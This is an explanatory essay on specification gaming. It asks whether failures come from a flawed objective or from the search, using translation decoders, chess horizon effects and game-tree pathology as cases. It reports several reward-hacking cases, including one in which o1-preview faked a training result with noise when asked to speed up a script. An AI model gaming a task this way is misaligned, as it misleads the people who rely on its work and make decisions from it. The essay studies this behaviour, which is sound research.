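# How Planning and Search Algorithms Contribute to Specification Gaming

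## How to tell a bad objective from a bad search

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the objective its designers wrote down but fails to do what they wanted. By 2020, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had collected about 60 cases, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described some of the best known. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

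Both systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Krakovna and colleagues blame such cases on "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". This is hard to dispute for the Lego arm, since flipping the block does raise its bottom face. But they write in the same article that the algorithm also matters, because a very good one may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. The poorer one would then end up closer to what the designers intended.

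The algorithm can also cause a failure when the stated objective, added up properly, favours the intended behaviour. It may have looked too few steps ahead, relied on a faulty prediction, or never tried the right course of action. To an onlooker, the result can look just like the boat, with the system collecting easy points and ignoring the task. Rewriting the reward would then change a part that already worked. Choosing the right fix requires working out how much of the failure comes from the objective and how much from the optimizer, the procedure that searches for high scores.

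### When two rewards disagree

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares policies, a policy being a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the true reward function, which captures what the designers want, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be the total it can expect under the proxy, the reward function they actually use. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

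$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these at 1 and 2, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete, but it is safe, because any plan that scores higher on those two rooms does so by at least one point, and the omitted kitchen can cancel at most one point.

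Skalse and colleagues assume very little about the optimizer. They define "optimising" as running some search process that tends towards policies with higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches the best one. They chose this definition because reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal, and they note that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy.

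Because of this caution, hackability describes only a possibility and does not determine which policy a particular optimizer will find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy performs well, badly or disastrously. The optimizer does enter the definition indirectly, through the set $\Pi$, since an optimizer that can reach only a few policies in effect works with a smaller $\Pi$. The choice of $\Pi$ matters a great deal, because if it includes every randomized policy, only trivial pairs are unhackable.

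### What a planner does

A planner is an algorithm that compares possible actions, or sequences of actions, and picks the one it ranks highest. A chess program, for example, works through sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Planners and training algorithms are both optimizers, but training algorithms search among policies instead of actions.

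Almost no planner can try every option, so planners search only some of them. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out that a translation system with a vocabulary of 32,000 items has more possible outputs of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The simplest way to limit a search is by depth. A planner counts consequences only up to a certain number of steps ahead, called its horizon. A reward beyond the horizon has no effect on the planner's choice unless something stands in for it, usually a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb for estimating the value of whatever the search has not reached. A chess program, for example, might count the pieces left on the board. *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2004) explains that in translation, the heuristic estimates the cost of completing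 a half-finished sentence. If the estimate is too high, the search may discard the best translation before finishing it.

Planners also limit how many candidates they keep. Beam search, the standard method in neural translation when Stahlberg and Byrne wrote, starts from an empty sentence and extends it by every possible next word. It scores the results, keeps the best few and extends each of those, until the top candidate is a finished sentence. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of one, the method is greedy, which means it takes the highest-scoring next word each time and never goes back.

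A bad heuristic can make a search fail when the search keeps only a limited number of candidates. *Decoding Algorithm in Statistical Machine Translation* (Wang and Waibel, 1997) describes a translation program whose heuristic overestimated the scores of words still to come, so unfinished long sentences outranked short ones. The program kept at most 20,000 candidates, and the long ones filled the list and permanently displaced the short ones. With a single list, the program returned a translation for only 32 of 120 test sentences. Giving each sentence length its own list raised that number to 83.

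Finally, a planner needs a way to predict what its actions lead to. In chess, the rules provide this. A robot or a self-driving car may instead rely on a learned model, often a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what happens next. Researchers call this a world model. The planner simulates its actions in the model and ranks them by the predicted results, so the model's errors carry over into the ranking.

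### The test

Translation researchers developed a test for whether a bad output comes from the objective or the search. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) described a system built at IBM that gave every candidate sentence a probability and searched for the most probable one. The search could cover only a fraction of the candidates. When the output was a bad translation, they proposed comparing its score with the score of the sentence a human translator would have had in mind. If the bad output scores higher, the scoring model is at fault. If it scores lower, the search has missed a higher-scoring sentence, which Brown and colleagues called a search error. Wang and Waibel later called the first case a "modeling error".

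Brown's system used a single score both as its objective and to rank candidates. In other planners these can differ, so the test needs three quantities. Let $U$ measure the intended goal, which is what the designers want whether or not they wrote it down. Let $R$ be the stated objective, which is the score, reward or win condition the system has to maximize. Let $E$ be the estimate the planner actually uses to rank its options. Suppose the planner picks action $a$ although another available action $b$ scores higher on $U$.

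| Stated objective | Estimate | Verdict | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R(a) \ge R(b)$ | any | objective-driven failure | the objective |
| $R(a) < R(b)$ | $E(a) \ge E(b)$ | estimate error | the horizon, heuristic or learned model |
| $R(a) < R(b)$ | $E(a) < E(b)$ | search error | the search |

Estimate errors and search errors are both optimizer-driven, because in each case the objective scored the good action higher but the planner chose the bad one. Here $E$ is the score that would be used to choose between finished candidates. Scores that only determine which unfinished candidates are kept belong to the search, so a short correct sentence that is dropped from Wang and Waibel's crowded list counts as a search error.

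### A fork in the road

The same behaviour can result from a bad objective or a bad search. For example, a vehicle comes to a fork. The left road gives 1 point per step for 20 steps. The right road, which the designers want the vehicle to take, gives nothing until step 10, when it gives 50 points and the episode ends. The stated objective is total points, so the right road is worth 50 and the left road 20.

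With a horizon of 5, the planner counts 5 points on the left and none on the right, so it goes left. The objective is sound, since $R$ gives the right road 30 more points than the left. The search is also sound, since the planner evaluated both roads. The error is in the planner's estimate, which leaves out points beyond the horizon. The same error occurs at every horizon below 10. At 10 or more, the estimate includes the 50 points on the right, and the planner goes right.

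Now let the left road pay 3 points a step, or 60 in all.

| Horizon | Right road | Left at 1 a step | Choice | Left at 3 a step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | left | 15 | left |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | left | 27 | left |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | right | 30 | right |
| 16 | 50 | 16 | right | 48 | right |
| 17 | 50 | 17 | right | 51 | left |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | right | 60 | left |

With left at 3 points a step, the planner still goes right at horizons from 10 to 16. At 17 it counts 51 points on the left against 50 on the right and turns left. It will keep turning left at any greater depth, because the objective itself now favours the left road. Searching deeper fixes the failure caused by the short horizon but reveals the one caused by the reward.

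The middle rows can be misleading. A planner with a horizon of 12 does what the designers want only because it undercounts the points on the left road, and this error cancels the error in the objective. Designers who test at that horizon will conclude that their reward is fine, and the problem will appear when a faster computer lets the planner look further ahead. The top rows can also mislead. With left at 3 points, a planner with a horizon of 5 goes left and the test returns "objective-driven", even though its short calculation doesn't include the 60 points. That verdict is still the useful one, because lengthening the horizon would help for a while and then stop helping.

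The fork can also produce a search error. Suppose left again earns 1 point per step, and the planner has the full 20 steps but uses a beam of width one. After one step, left has 1 point and right has 0, so the beam drops the right road and never reaches the 50 points. Under the planner's own objective, the full trip would have scored 50 on the right road and 20 on the left. A beam of width two keeps both roads and picks the right-hand one.

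### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A short horizon makes estimates wrong in a predictable direction, while random errors cause problems partly because the planner chooses the option with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that analysts who choose this way should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. An option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive, so the chosen option's value tends to be overestimated.

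The proof takes one line. Let option $i$ have true value $v_i$ and unbiased estimate $X_i$, and let $s$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_s] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i] = \max_i v_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_s].$$

On average, the winner's estimated value is at least the true value of the best option, and its own true value is at most that. *SAFER* (2026) applies this result to self-driving cars that plan with a learned world model, and derives from it that the average overestimate is at least as large as the expected regret, which is the average value lost by not picking the best option.

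The size of the effect depends on how many options compete. Suppose they are all equally good and each estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected overestimate is then just the expected maximum of the errors. For 10 options it is about 1.5 and for 100 about 2.5, according to the tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the approximations there put it at about 3.2 for 1,000. Growth is slow, since the maximum stays below $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, but it does not stop. When the options really do differ in value, the curse weakens. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own figures puts the expected disappointment for three options at 0.85 when they are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one unit apart and 0.07 when they lie three units apart. (The original paper had printed 0.22 for the middle case, because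 of a fault in the simulation.)

Overestimating the winner does no harm if it is the right winner, and if all the estimates are equally noisy, the highest is still a sensible pick. But when some estimates are noisier than others, considering more candidates can make the planner's choice worse. Suppose one option is worth 2 and the planner knows this exactly, while the rest are worth nothing and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. With 10 worthless options, the chance that at least one of them scores above 2 is about 21 per cent. With 100 it is 90 per cent, and with 1,000 it is a near certainty. The planner goes from being mostly right to almost always wrong, even though the objective and the quality of the estimates stay the same.

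Learned models tend to produce this uneven noise because their predictions are least reliable where they had little training data. *SAFER* finds that maximization favours candidates whose value the model overestimates, typically ones the training data do not cover. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a language model writes a mathematical argument step by step and a second model, the verifier, scores the partial arguments. The failures there also come from the verifier's largest overestimates, and the same amount of noise is far more dangerous when most of the candidates are bad.

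That paper also finds that a wider beam helps. This is consistent with the last few paragraphs, because keeping more candidates is different from scoring more of them. A greedy search goes wrong as soon as one bad candidate outscores every good one, while a search that keeps five goes wrong only if five bad candidates outscore every good one at once. A wider beam makes this failure rarer but still possible.

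Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before comparing the options, the analyst moves each estimate towards what seemed plausible beforehand, adjusting the noisiest estimates most. In the example above, this would lower the estimates for the worthless options and leave the reliable 2 ranked first.

### Two experiments that help

Some of the numbers in the test's inequalities are hard to get in a real system. It is often easier to change the optimizer and watch what happens.

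One experiment is to vary the search budget, meaning the depth, width, number of samples or number of iterations. A search error should disappear once the search is thorough enough to find the good action. If a short horizon caused the failure, changing the depth should affect it, but changing the width should not. If more search makes the behaviour worse, the cause may be a faulty objective or a noisy estimate. Measuring the stated objective $R$ on the actions actually taken distinguishes the two. When the objective is at fault, $R$ rises while $U$ falls. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments with this pattern, in which both rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. When noise is at fault, the estimate rises while $R$ falls.

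Success or failure in this experiment is only limited evidence. Brown and colleagues warned that fixing the search may only find an even more probable sentence that is also wrong. They wrote that a search error is "not an acquittal of either the language model or the translation model".

The other experiment is to keep the objective and change the optimizer. Germann and colleagues ran three search programs on the same translation model: a slow one that always finds the highest-scoring sentence in the search space, an intermediate one, and a fast greedy one. On 101 French sentences of eight words each, the programs made 0, 20 and 43 search errors respectively, but produced 76, 75 and 75 faulty translations. Nearly all the faulty translations were therefore due to the shared model.

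Germann and colleagues also broke down the greedy program's 43 search errors. In 4 cases the highest-scoring sentence was a perfect translation and the program missed it. In 5 cases the program's output was perfect and the highest-scoring sentence was not, which they call a fortuitous search error. In 33 cases both were faulty, and in the remaining one both were perfect. A search that always found the highest-scoring sentence would therefore have fixed four translations and spoiled five. The sample is small and relies on a human evaluator's judgement, but it shows the same pattern in real sentences as the fork at a horizon of 12.

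In a small enough environment, an exact calculation can replace the search. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom tool in which students edit the rewards of a simple environment and watch a program learn. The program heads for a pit whether students make it worth 5 points or 20, but computing the best possible policy under each set of rewards shows that the causes differ. At 20 points, the pit is the best choice under the edited reward, so the program has learned correctly and the reward is bad. At 5 points, the pit is not the best choice, and the program has settled for a shortcut because it has not optimized well enough. *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the 5-point case was first mistaken for reward hacking.

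### What the verdict depends on

The verdict can depend on which $b$ we compare with $a$. In the earlier fork with left at 3 points, left beats right by 60 to 50, so the failure is objective-driven. But if a third road also reaches the destination the designers want and scores 65 in total, then compared with that road, a planner that goes left has failed by the stated objective too, and the optimizer is to blame.

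One acceptable action with a higher $R$ than $a$ is enough to show that a failure is optimizer-driven. Showing that it is objective-driven in the full sense is harder, because $a$ has to score at least as well as every acceptable alternative, and usually nobody can list them all. Wang and Waibel met the same difficulty with translations. A reference translation that scores higher than the output proves a search error, but one that scores lower doesn't rule it out, since some other legitimate translation might score higher than both.

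*Search or Scoring?* (2026) applies the older two-way test to planners with world models. It labels a failure a search failure if a known solution scores better under the planner's own objective than every candidate the planner tried, and a scoring failure otherwise. The label applies only to that solution and those candidates. A scoring label doesn't rule out another solution that the planner missed, and a search label doesn't guarantee that a larger search would succeed. Labels can also change within a task. In one task, doubling the distance to the goal turned half of one world model's failures into scoring failures.

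The verdict also depends on what counts as the objective. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a bug in the simulator made possible. If $R$ is the distance the simulator reports, sliding scores well and the failure is objective-driven. If $R$ is the distance the robot would cover under real physics, the simulator only estimates $R$, and the failure is an estimate error. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the two define the task jointly.

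Discounting raises the same question about the horizon. Many systems multiply a reward by some factor for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.7, the 50 points at step 10 shrink to about 1.4, while the left road at 1 point a step is worth about 2.3, so the system goes left. If the designers chose the factor because they care less about later points, it belongs to $R$ and the objective is at fault. If they chose it to make the algorithm converge faster, it belongs to $E$. The code is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why the designers chose the factor.

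For language models, the term "reward hacking" is used for two different things, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training against a flawed reward function reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that someone has set it in words. When the testing organization METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did, the model made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to imitate the result of training. The stated objective here is the request and its measure of speed, and the cheat does well on that measure. Nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether the cheat would also have scored well on the reward used to train o1-preview. Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming often occur together,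 but models have also learned to game tasks when the labels they trained on were perfect.

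## Chess programs that delay a loss they cannot avoid

In chess, the intended goal and the stated objective are both to win the game, so a mismatch between them cannot explain a program's bad moves. Yet the chess programs of the 1960s and 1970s regularly gave away pieces for nothing, sometimes on several moves in a row. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this behaviour the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the rule that ends the search and the formula that scores the positions where the search ends.

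### Searching to a fixed depth

Programmers picture the possible moves and replies as a branching tree, and call one move by one side a ply. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of about 35 possible moves per position, so a search five plies deep ends in about 52 million positions, and searching to the end of the game is not feasible. The program therefore stops at a fixed depth and scores the positions there with a heuristic called the evaluation function. Most of the score is material, the total value of one side's pieces minus the other's. Smaller terms cover factors such as mobility and king safety.

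From these scores the program works backwards by minimax, a rule that assumes best play by both sides. Let $e(s)$ be the evaluation of position $s$ from the program's point of view, and let $s_m$ be the position after move $m$. The value of $s$ with $d$ plies left to search is

$$V_d(s)=\begin{cases} e(s) & \text{if } d=0,\\ \max_m V_{d-1}(s_m) & \text{if it is the program's turn},\\ \min_m V_{d-1}(s_m) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn}.\end{cases}$$

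The program plays the move that leads to the highest value, so this value is its estimate $E$.

A chess program can skip most of the search tree by using alpha-beta pruning, which drops moves once they are proven unable to change the result. With 35 legal moves in each position, searched in an ideal order, a five-ply search needs only $35^3 + 35^2 - 1 = 44{,}099$ of the 52 million final positions. Because the pruning is exact, any bad move the program picks comes from the scores assigned at the cut-off.

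A bare count of material at the cut-off fails almost immediately. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which a program looking one ply ahead captures a rook with its queen, because it counts the pieces before the opponent can take the queen. Programmers therefore added a second, narrower search that starts at the cut-off and continues until the position is quiet. In its simplest form, this quiescence search considers only captures. When it is the program's turn, it replaces $e(s)$ with

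$$Q(s)=\max\Big(e(s),\ \max_{c} Q(s_c)\Big),$$

where $c$ runs over the available captures and the first term allows for making none. When it is the opponent's turn, both maxima become minima.

### The trapped bishop

Berliner's main example assumes a search of three plies followed by captures. The program plays White, and a black pawn on b5 attacks its bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then another black pawn advances from c5 to c4 and traps it. White will lose the bishop and can at best get a pawn for it.

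*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation. The table shows the change in White's material after each ply, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3.25 and a rook as 5. The last column adds the moves that the search leaves out, in which Black's pawn reaches c4 and White gives up the bishop for it.

| White's option | Ply 1 | Ply 2 | Ply 3 | Captures after cut-off | Estimate | Actual result |
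|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1: retreat | Bb3: 0 | c4: 0 | Bxc4: +1 | bxc4: −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Move 1: push a pawn | e5: 0 | dxe5: −1 | Bb3: −1 | none | −1 | −3.25 |
| Move 2: retreat | Bb3: −1 | c4: −1 | Bxc4: 0 | bxc4: −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| Move 2: trade rook for bishop | Rxd7: +2.25 | Nxd7: −2.75 | Bb3: −2.75 | none | −2.75 | −5 |

The pawn push diverts Black because the pawn attacks a black knight. If Black ignores it and takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level, so Black does better to capture the pawn. The push and the capture use two plies. The bishop retreats on the third, and the search ends there, one ply before Black's pawn reaches c4. Since that pawn move isn't a capture, the quiescence search leaves it out too. The program therefore counts the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost, for a score of −1, which is better than −2.25.

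On the next move, the pawn is gone but the threat is still there, so the program does the same thing with its rook, trading it for a black bishop. Berliner reports watching programs continue this way for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $L$ be the unavoidable loss, and let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be the costs of the diversions that push it past the cut-off. The program prefers the diversions whenever

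$$c_1+\dots+c_k < L,$$

although it will end up paying $L + c_1+\dots+c_k$. A three-ply search needs only one diversion at a time, and it makes a fresh comparison on every move, with earlier losses already written off. Here it pays 1 and then 1.75. Each is less than the 2.25 at stake, but together they are more. A five-ply search would have to count both at once, and on these lines it would let the bishop go immediately. (If a delay costs nothing and can last for ever, the comparison favours it every time, which is roughly how a Tetris program came to pause its game.)

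By the test, this is an estimate error, because the search examined both first moves and the estimate ranked the worse one higher. The designers told the program to maximize material, and the pawn push is worse by that measure too, at −3.25 against −2.25 once the count includes the moves just past the cut-off, so their objective was not at fault.

A different objection is that losing a bishop may lose the game anyway, in which case losing a pawn too does not change the result. Friedel gives a position where this objection does not apply, because Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead pushed four pawns in front of the white bishop, one after another, to keep the rook, and so drew a game they could have won.

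### Taking a gain too early

Berliner called delaying a loss the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain early when it could have had a better form of it by waiting. Earlier writers had largely overlooked the positive effect.

In one of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn two steps from the far end of the board, where it would become a queen. A three-ply search finds that pushing the pawn one step forces Black to give up a knight for it, a net gain of 2.25. White then faces what he calls the "formidable task" of forcing checkmate with only a bishop and a knight. Two quiet bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, would have let the pawn become a queen without this trade. But the new queen would appear only after the search's cut-off, so the estimate does not count it.

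Berliner thought the problem here was missing knowledge rather than the search, since even five plies would not be enough. In his view, the program should have recorded the pawn as an asset and compared ways of using it. This is still an estimate error, because such knowledge would go in the evaluation function. Whether the error affects the stated objective depends on the program's endgame skill, since a program that can carry out the bishop-and-knight checkmate will win either way.

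The positive effect can also involve a gain that doesn't exist. In another position, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-ply search chooses to exchange pawns, exchange rooks, and put the knight on the square at the fifth ply. The evaluation function then awards points for the knight's placement, because the search ends just before Black's pawn drives it away. By the time the game has advanced far enough for the search to include that pawn move, the program has already made the first exchange.

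### Why the remedies move the problem

The quiescence search moves the evaluation from a fixed depth to the first quiet position, so its result depends on which positions count as quiet. If the search considers only captures, the trapped bishop looks safe. Marsland found that the methods of 1991 were weak on forks, where one piece attacks two others, and on threats of checkmate. Programmers can include more kinds of moves, but each addition makes the search larger. Adding checks makes it examine two to three times as many positions, according to the programming guide *Quiescence Search*, and most modern engines leave them out for that reason.

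Another early remedy, used in Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program, was to search any new best line two plies further before accepting it. In the bishop example, this would reveal the pawn's advance to c4. But the program would still miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not be an adequate cure.

Marsland shows how long a loss can be delayed, using a position based on a study by Hermann Kaindl. A white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and Black can block the diagonal with four pawns in turn. White needs one move to capture each pawn, so after eight plies the queen is still on the board. A program searching to that depth may conclude that giving up four pawns saved the queen. A queen is usually worth about nine pawns, so the program would prefer this line to losing the queen. Checkmate is worse than any loss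 of material, so a program would give up any amount of material to delay it.

Extensions let the search go deeper along particular lines. Hyatt (2006) explains the most common kind in *What is horizon effect?* A player in check has to respond to it, even with a chance to capture the enemy queen, so a series of checks can push the capture past the cut-off. Programs therefore add a ply to the search for every check. A check and its reply take two plies, so with one added, the same delay needs about twice as many checks. Adding two would prevent the delay, but then a sequence of checks would never use up any depth. The programmer H. G. Muller ran into this problem when trying to stop a program from delaying an unavoidable checkmate with pointless blocking moves. Muller warns in *Horizon detection* that extending the replies as well as the checks produces "a very bad search explosion".

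The Deep Thought team introduced a more general method, singular extensions, in 1988. When one move scores far better than all its alternatives, the program searches that move more deeply, whether or not it is a check or a capture. This helps with forced sequences, but the extended line also has to end at some position, which the evaluation function then scores.

Berliner wanted to remove the boundary altogether, so his program, CAPS-II, had no fixed depth limit and used the same rules throughout the search. It stopped searching a line based on its analysis of the position. CAPS-II regularly reached ten plies, when the best programs of the day reached five, and did well on tactical puzzles. By Berliner's own account, it did not play very good chess, and it missed some solutions that a shallow exhaustive search would have found.

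The effect became rare mostly because programs got faster, though programmers have disagreed about how much credit speed deserves. In a 1998 exchange preserved in Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Hyatt, who co-wrote the 1983 world champion Cray Blitz, advised that there was little to do except get faster. Amir Ban replied that exposure to the effect usually limits a program's strength more than its search depth does, and that searching deeper in general is a poor way to reduce it. They agreed that nobody can eliminate the effect.

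Greater depth also makes the remaining errors less harmful. As Mediocre Chess points out, a mistaken gain 20 plies away rarely depends on the very next move, so the program has time to change its plan. (In some other games, a deeper search makes play worse.) Modern engines still contain the old remedy, quiescence search. *Quiescent Search* (2026) quotes a comment in one engine's source code that says it is there "to fight this horizon effect". ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes tricking today's programs this way as "almost impossible". Friedel wanted readers to experience the four-pawn blunder, so he cut a modern engine's thinking time to a thousandth of a second per move, but the engine still won. The blunders return when programmers limit an engine's depth to give weaker players a chance.

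### Kaissa gives away a rook

A program can also give up material for a good reason that nobody watching has noticed. On August 7, 1977, the Soviet program Kaissa, the reigning world computer champion, played Duke University's program Duchess in the first round of the second world championship in Toronto. On move 34, Duchess's queen gave check from the corner of the board. The obvious reply was to move the king. Kaissa instead blocked the check with its rook, which the queen captured without loss. Kaissa played on until move 48 and lost.

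The spectators, including strong players, thought the move was a malfunction. This seemed plausible because the programmers had changed Kaissa a few weeks earlier. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reported that the programmers had "failed to discover a bug" and that the bug had cost them the game.

Afterwards, the programmers entered the king move to find out why Kaissa had rejected it. The program answered with a forced checkmate that none of the spectators had found. White gives up its queen next to the black king, which has to take it. White then checks with the bishop, checks with a rook, and mates within two more moves. The line is ten plies long, including the king move.

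In the game recorded in Chess Programming Wiki's *WCCC 1977*, Kaissa had four legal replies to the check. Moving the king led to checkmate, either of two blocks with the queen lost the queen, and blocking with the rook lost only the rook. The rook move also removed the danger, because it freed the square the king needed to escape.

This looks the same as the trapped bishop because the program again gives up material for no visible return. Scoring the alternatives shows that the diversions in the bishop position only add to the loss, while here every other move was worse. The test requires a better action $b$ than the one the program chose, and the spectators had assumed that the king move was one.

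Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. A human player might instead have moved the king and hoped that Duchess would miss the queen sacrifice. If the objective is to beat this particular opponent, the king move could have been the better gamble, and Kaissa's error would have been to overestimate Duchess. The game does not show whether Duchess would have found the sacrifice.

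## Games and maps in which searching deeper gives worse moves

Around 1980, two researchers independently found that searching deeper does not always produce better moves. Deeper search had mostly overcome the horizon effect in chess programs, and programmers had come to assume that more depth means better moves. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which a deeper minimax search makes the choice of move more and more random. Donald Beal tried to calculate how much a search improves on its own evaluation function, and found that the searched values were slightly less trustworthy than the raw ones. But minimax was working well in almost every real game at the time, so the early analyses had clearly missed something, as Beal later wrote in *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999).

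Researchers call this effect game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology. It affects searches that stop before the end of the game, because a search that reaches the end uses exact results.

### Pearl's game

Nau's first examples were abstract trees. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) then showed the effect in a playable game, which Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search programs. The board is a grid of squares, each holding a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other cuts the remainder in half horizontally and discards one half, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1; otherwise the opponent wins. Such games are called P-games.

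A natural evaluation function is the number of 1s left on the board. Nau calculated how often a minimax search using this count picks the winning move when only one of the two moves wins. With 14 moves left, a one-ply search picks it 60 per cent of the time. Apart from one small rise, the figure falls as the search deepens, reaching 50 per cent at 12 plies, which is no better than chance. At 13 plies, the search gets close enough to the end of the game to pick the winning move every time.

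The count of 1s becomes a more accurate evaluation further down the tree. A one-ply search is right 60 per cent of the time with 14 moves left, 76 per cent with 7 left and 95 per cent with 3 left. A deeper search thus uses more accurate evaluations but still chooses worse moves. With seven or fewer moves left, however, the gain in accuracy was large enough that extra depth generally helped. Nau expected the decline to continue in games longer than 15 moves but could not check, because the machine crashed after about 48 hours of computing time on a run for 16 moves.

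### How errors grow on the way up

A simpler model shows where the errors come from. Suppose that every position has two moves, that each position is either won or lost for the player to move, and that the outcomes at the bottom of the tree are independent. Let $p$ be the share of won positions at some level. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so one level up the share is

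$$p' = 1 - p^2.$$

The share stays the same from level to level if $p = 1 - p^2$, which gives $p^* \approx 0.618$. This corresponds to the 0.382 in Pearl's game, which is $1 - 0.618$, because a final square holding a 1 is a loss for the player who would move next.

Now suppose that the evaluation function calls slightly too many positions won, so that the share at the cut-off is $p^* + \delta$. One level up it is

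$$1 - (p^* + \delta)^2 \approx p^* - 1.236\,\delta.$$

At each ply, the bias changes sign and grows by about 24 per cent, so a bias of 1 percentage point becomes about 8 points after ten plies. After 22 plies, nearly every position on the same level has the same label, and when both moves have the same label, the program has to choose at random.

Independent errors grow at the same rate. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) assumes an evaluation function that mislabels each position independently with probability $e$, and calculates how often a one-ply search then mislabels the parent position. The table also shows how common each kind of position is when $p = 0.618$.

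| The two available moves | Share of positions | Error after one ply | If $e$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| both lose | 38.2% | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 19% |
| one wins, one loses | 47.2% | $e(1-e)$ | 9% |
| both win | 14.6% | $e^2$ | 1% |

The average error rate is about 11.7 per cent, up from 10, and for very small errors the growth is again 24 per cent. Only the lost positions raise the error rate. A lost position looks won if the program overrates either move, because minimax always takes the higher value. Wilson and colleagues point out that every interesting game contains such positions, since otherwise the same player would always win.

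*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) applies the same recursion to any number of moves per turn, $b$. The break-even share of 1s, $w$, solves $(1-w)^b = w$, which gives 0.382 for two moves, 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for fifty. The paper proves that if the evaluation function gives its top score more often than this, with an allowance for limited dependence between positions, the probability that all the moves tie approaches 1 as the search deepens. The theorem covers evaluation functions with many possible scores, and it implies that games with many moves per turn are at greater risk. This is consistent with Nau's simulations of P-games. Six moves from the end, searching four plies instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 81 to 83 per cent with two moves per turn, but lowered it from 62 to 57 per cent with six.

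Pearl asked how quickly an evaluation function would have to improve with depth to keep deeper search from giving worse moves. According to Nau, the error has to fall by more than 50 per cent at each further step for a wide class of evaluation functions. In the simple recursion, the error grows by 24 per cent per ply, so a fall of only 19 per cent per ply would cancel the growth. Over two plies, a move by each player, the growth is 53 per cent, so part of the gap between the two requirements may come from whether a step means one ply or two.

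These are estimate errors, since the search examines both moves but ranks the losing one at least as high as the winning one. Unlike the boat that circles for points, a deep search in a P-game does badly even on the stated objective, because its choices get closer to random as depth increases. The added depth amplifies the estimate's errors without leading the program to any particular bad strategy.

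### Why chess mostly escapes

In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions because one move changes little, whereas the two halves of a P-game board are unrelated. To test whether this matters, Nau kept the rules and the evaluation function but filled the board differently. Each branch of the game tree received +1 or −1 at random, and a square held a 1 if the branches leading to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring positions share most of their branches, so they tend to have similar values. In these results, with 14 moves left, the pathology disappeared.

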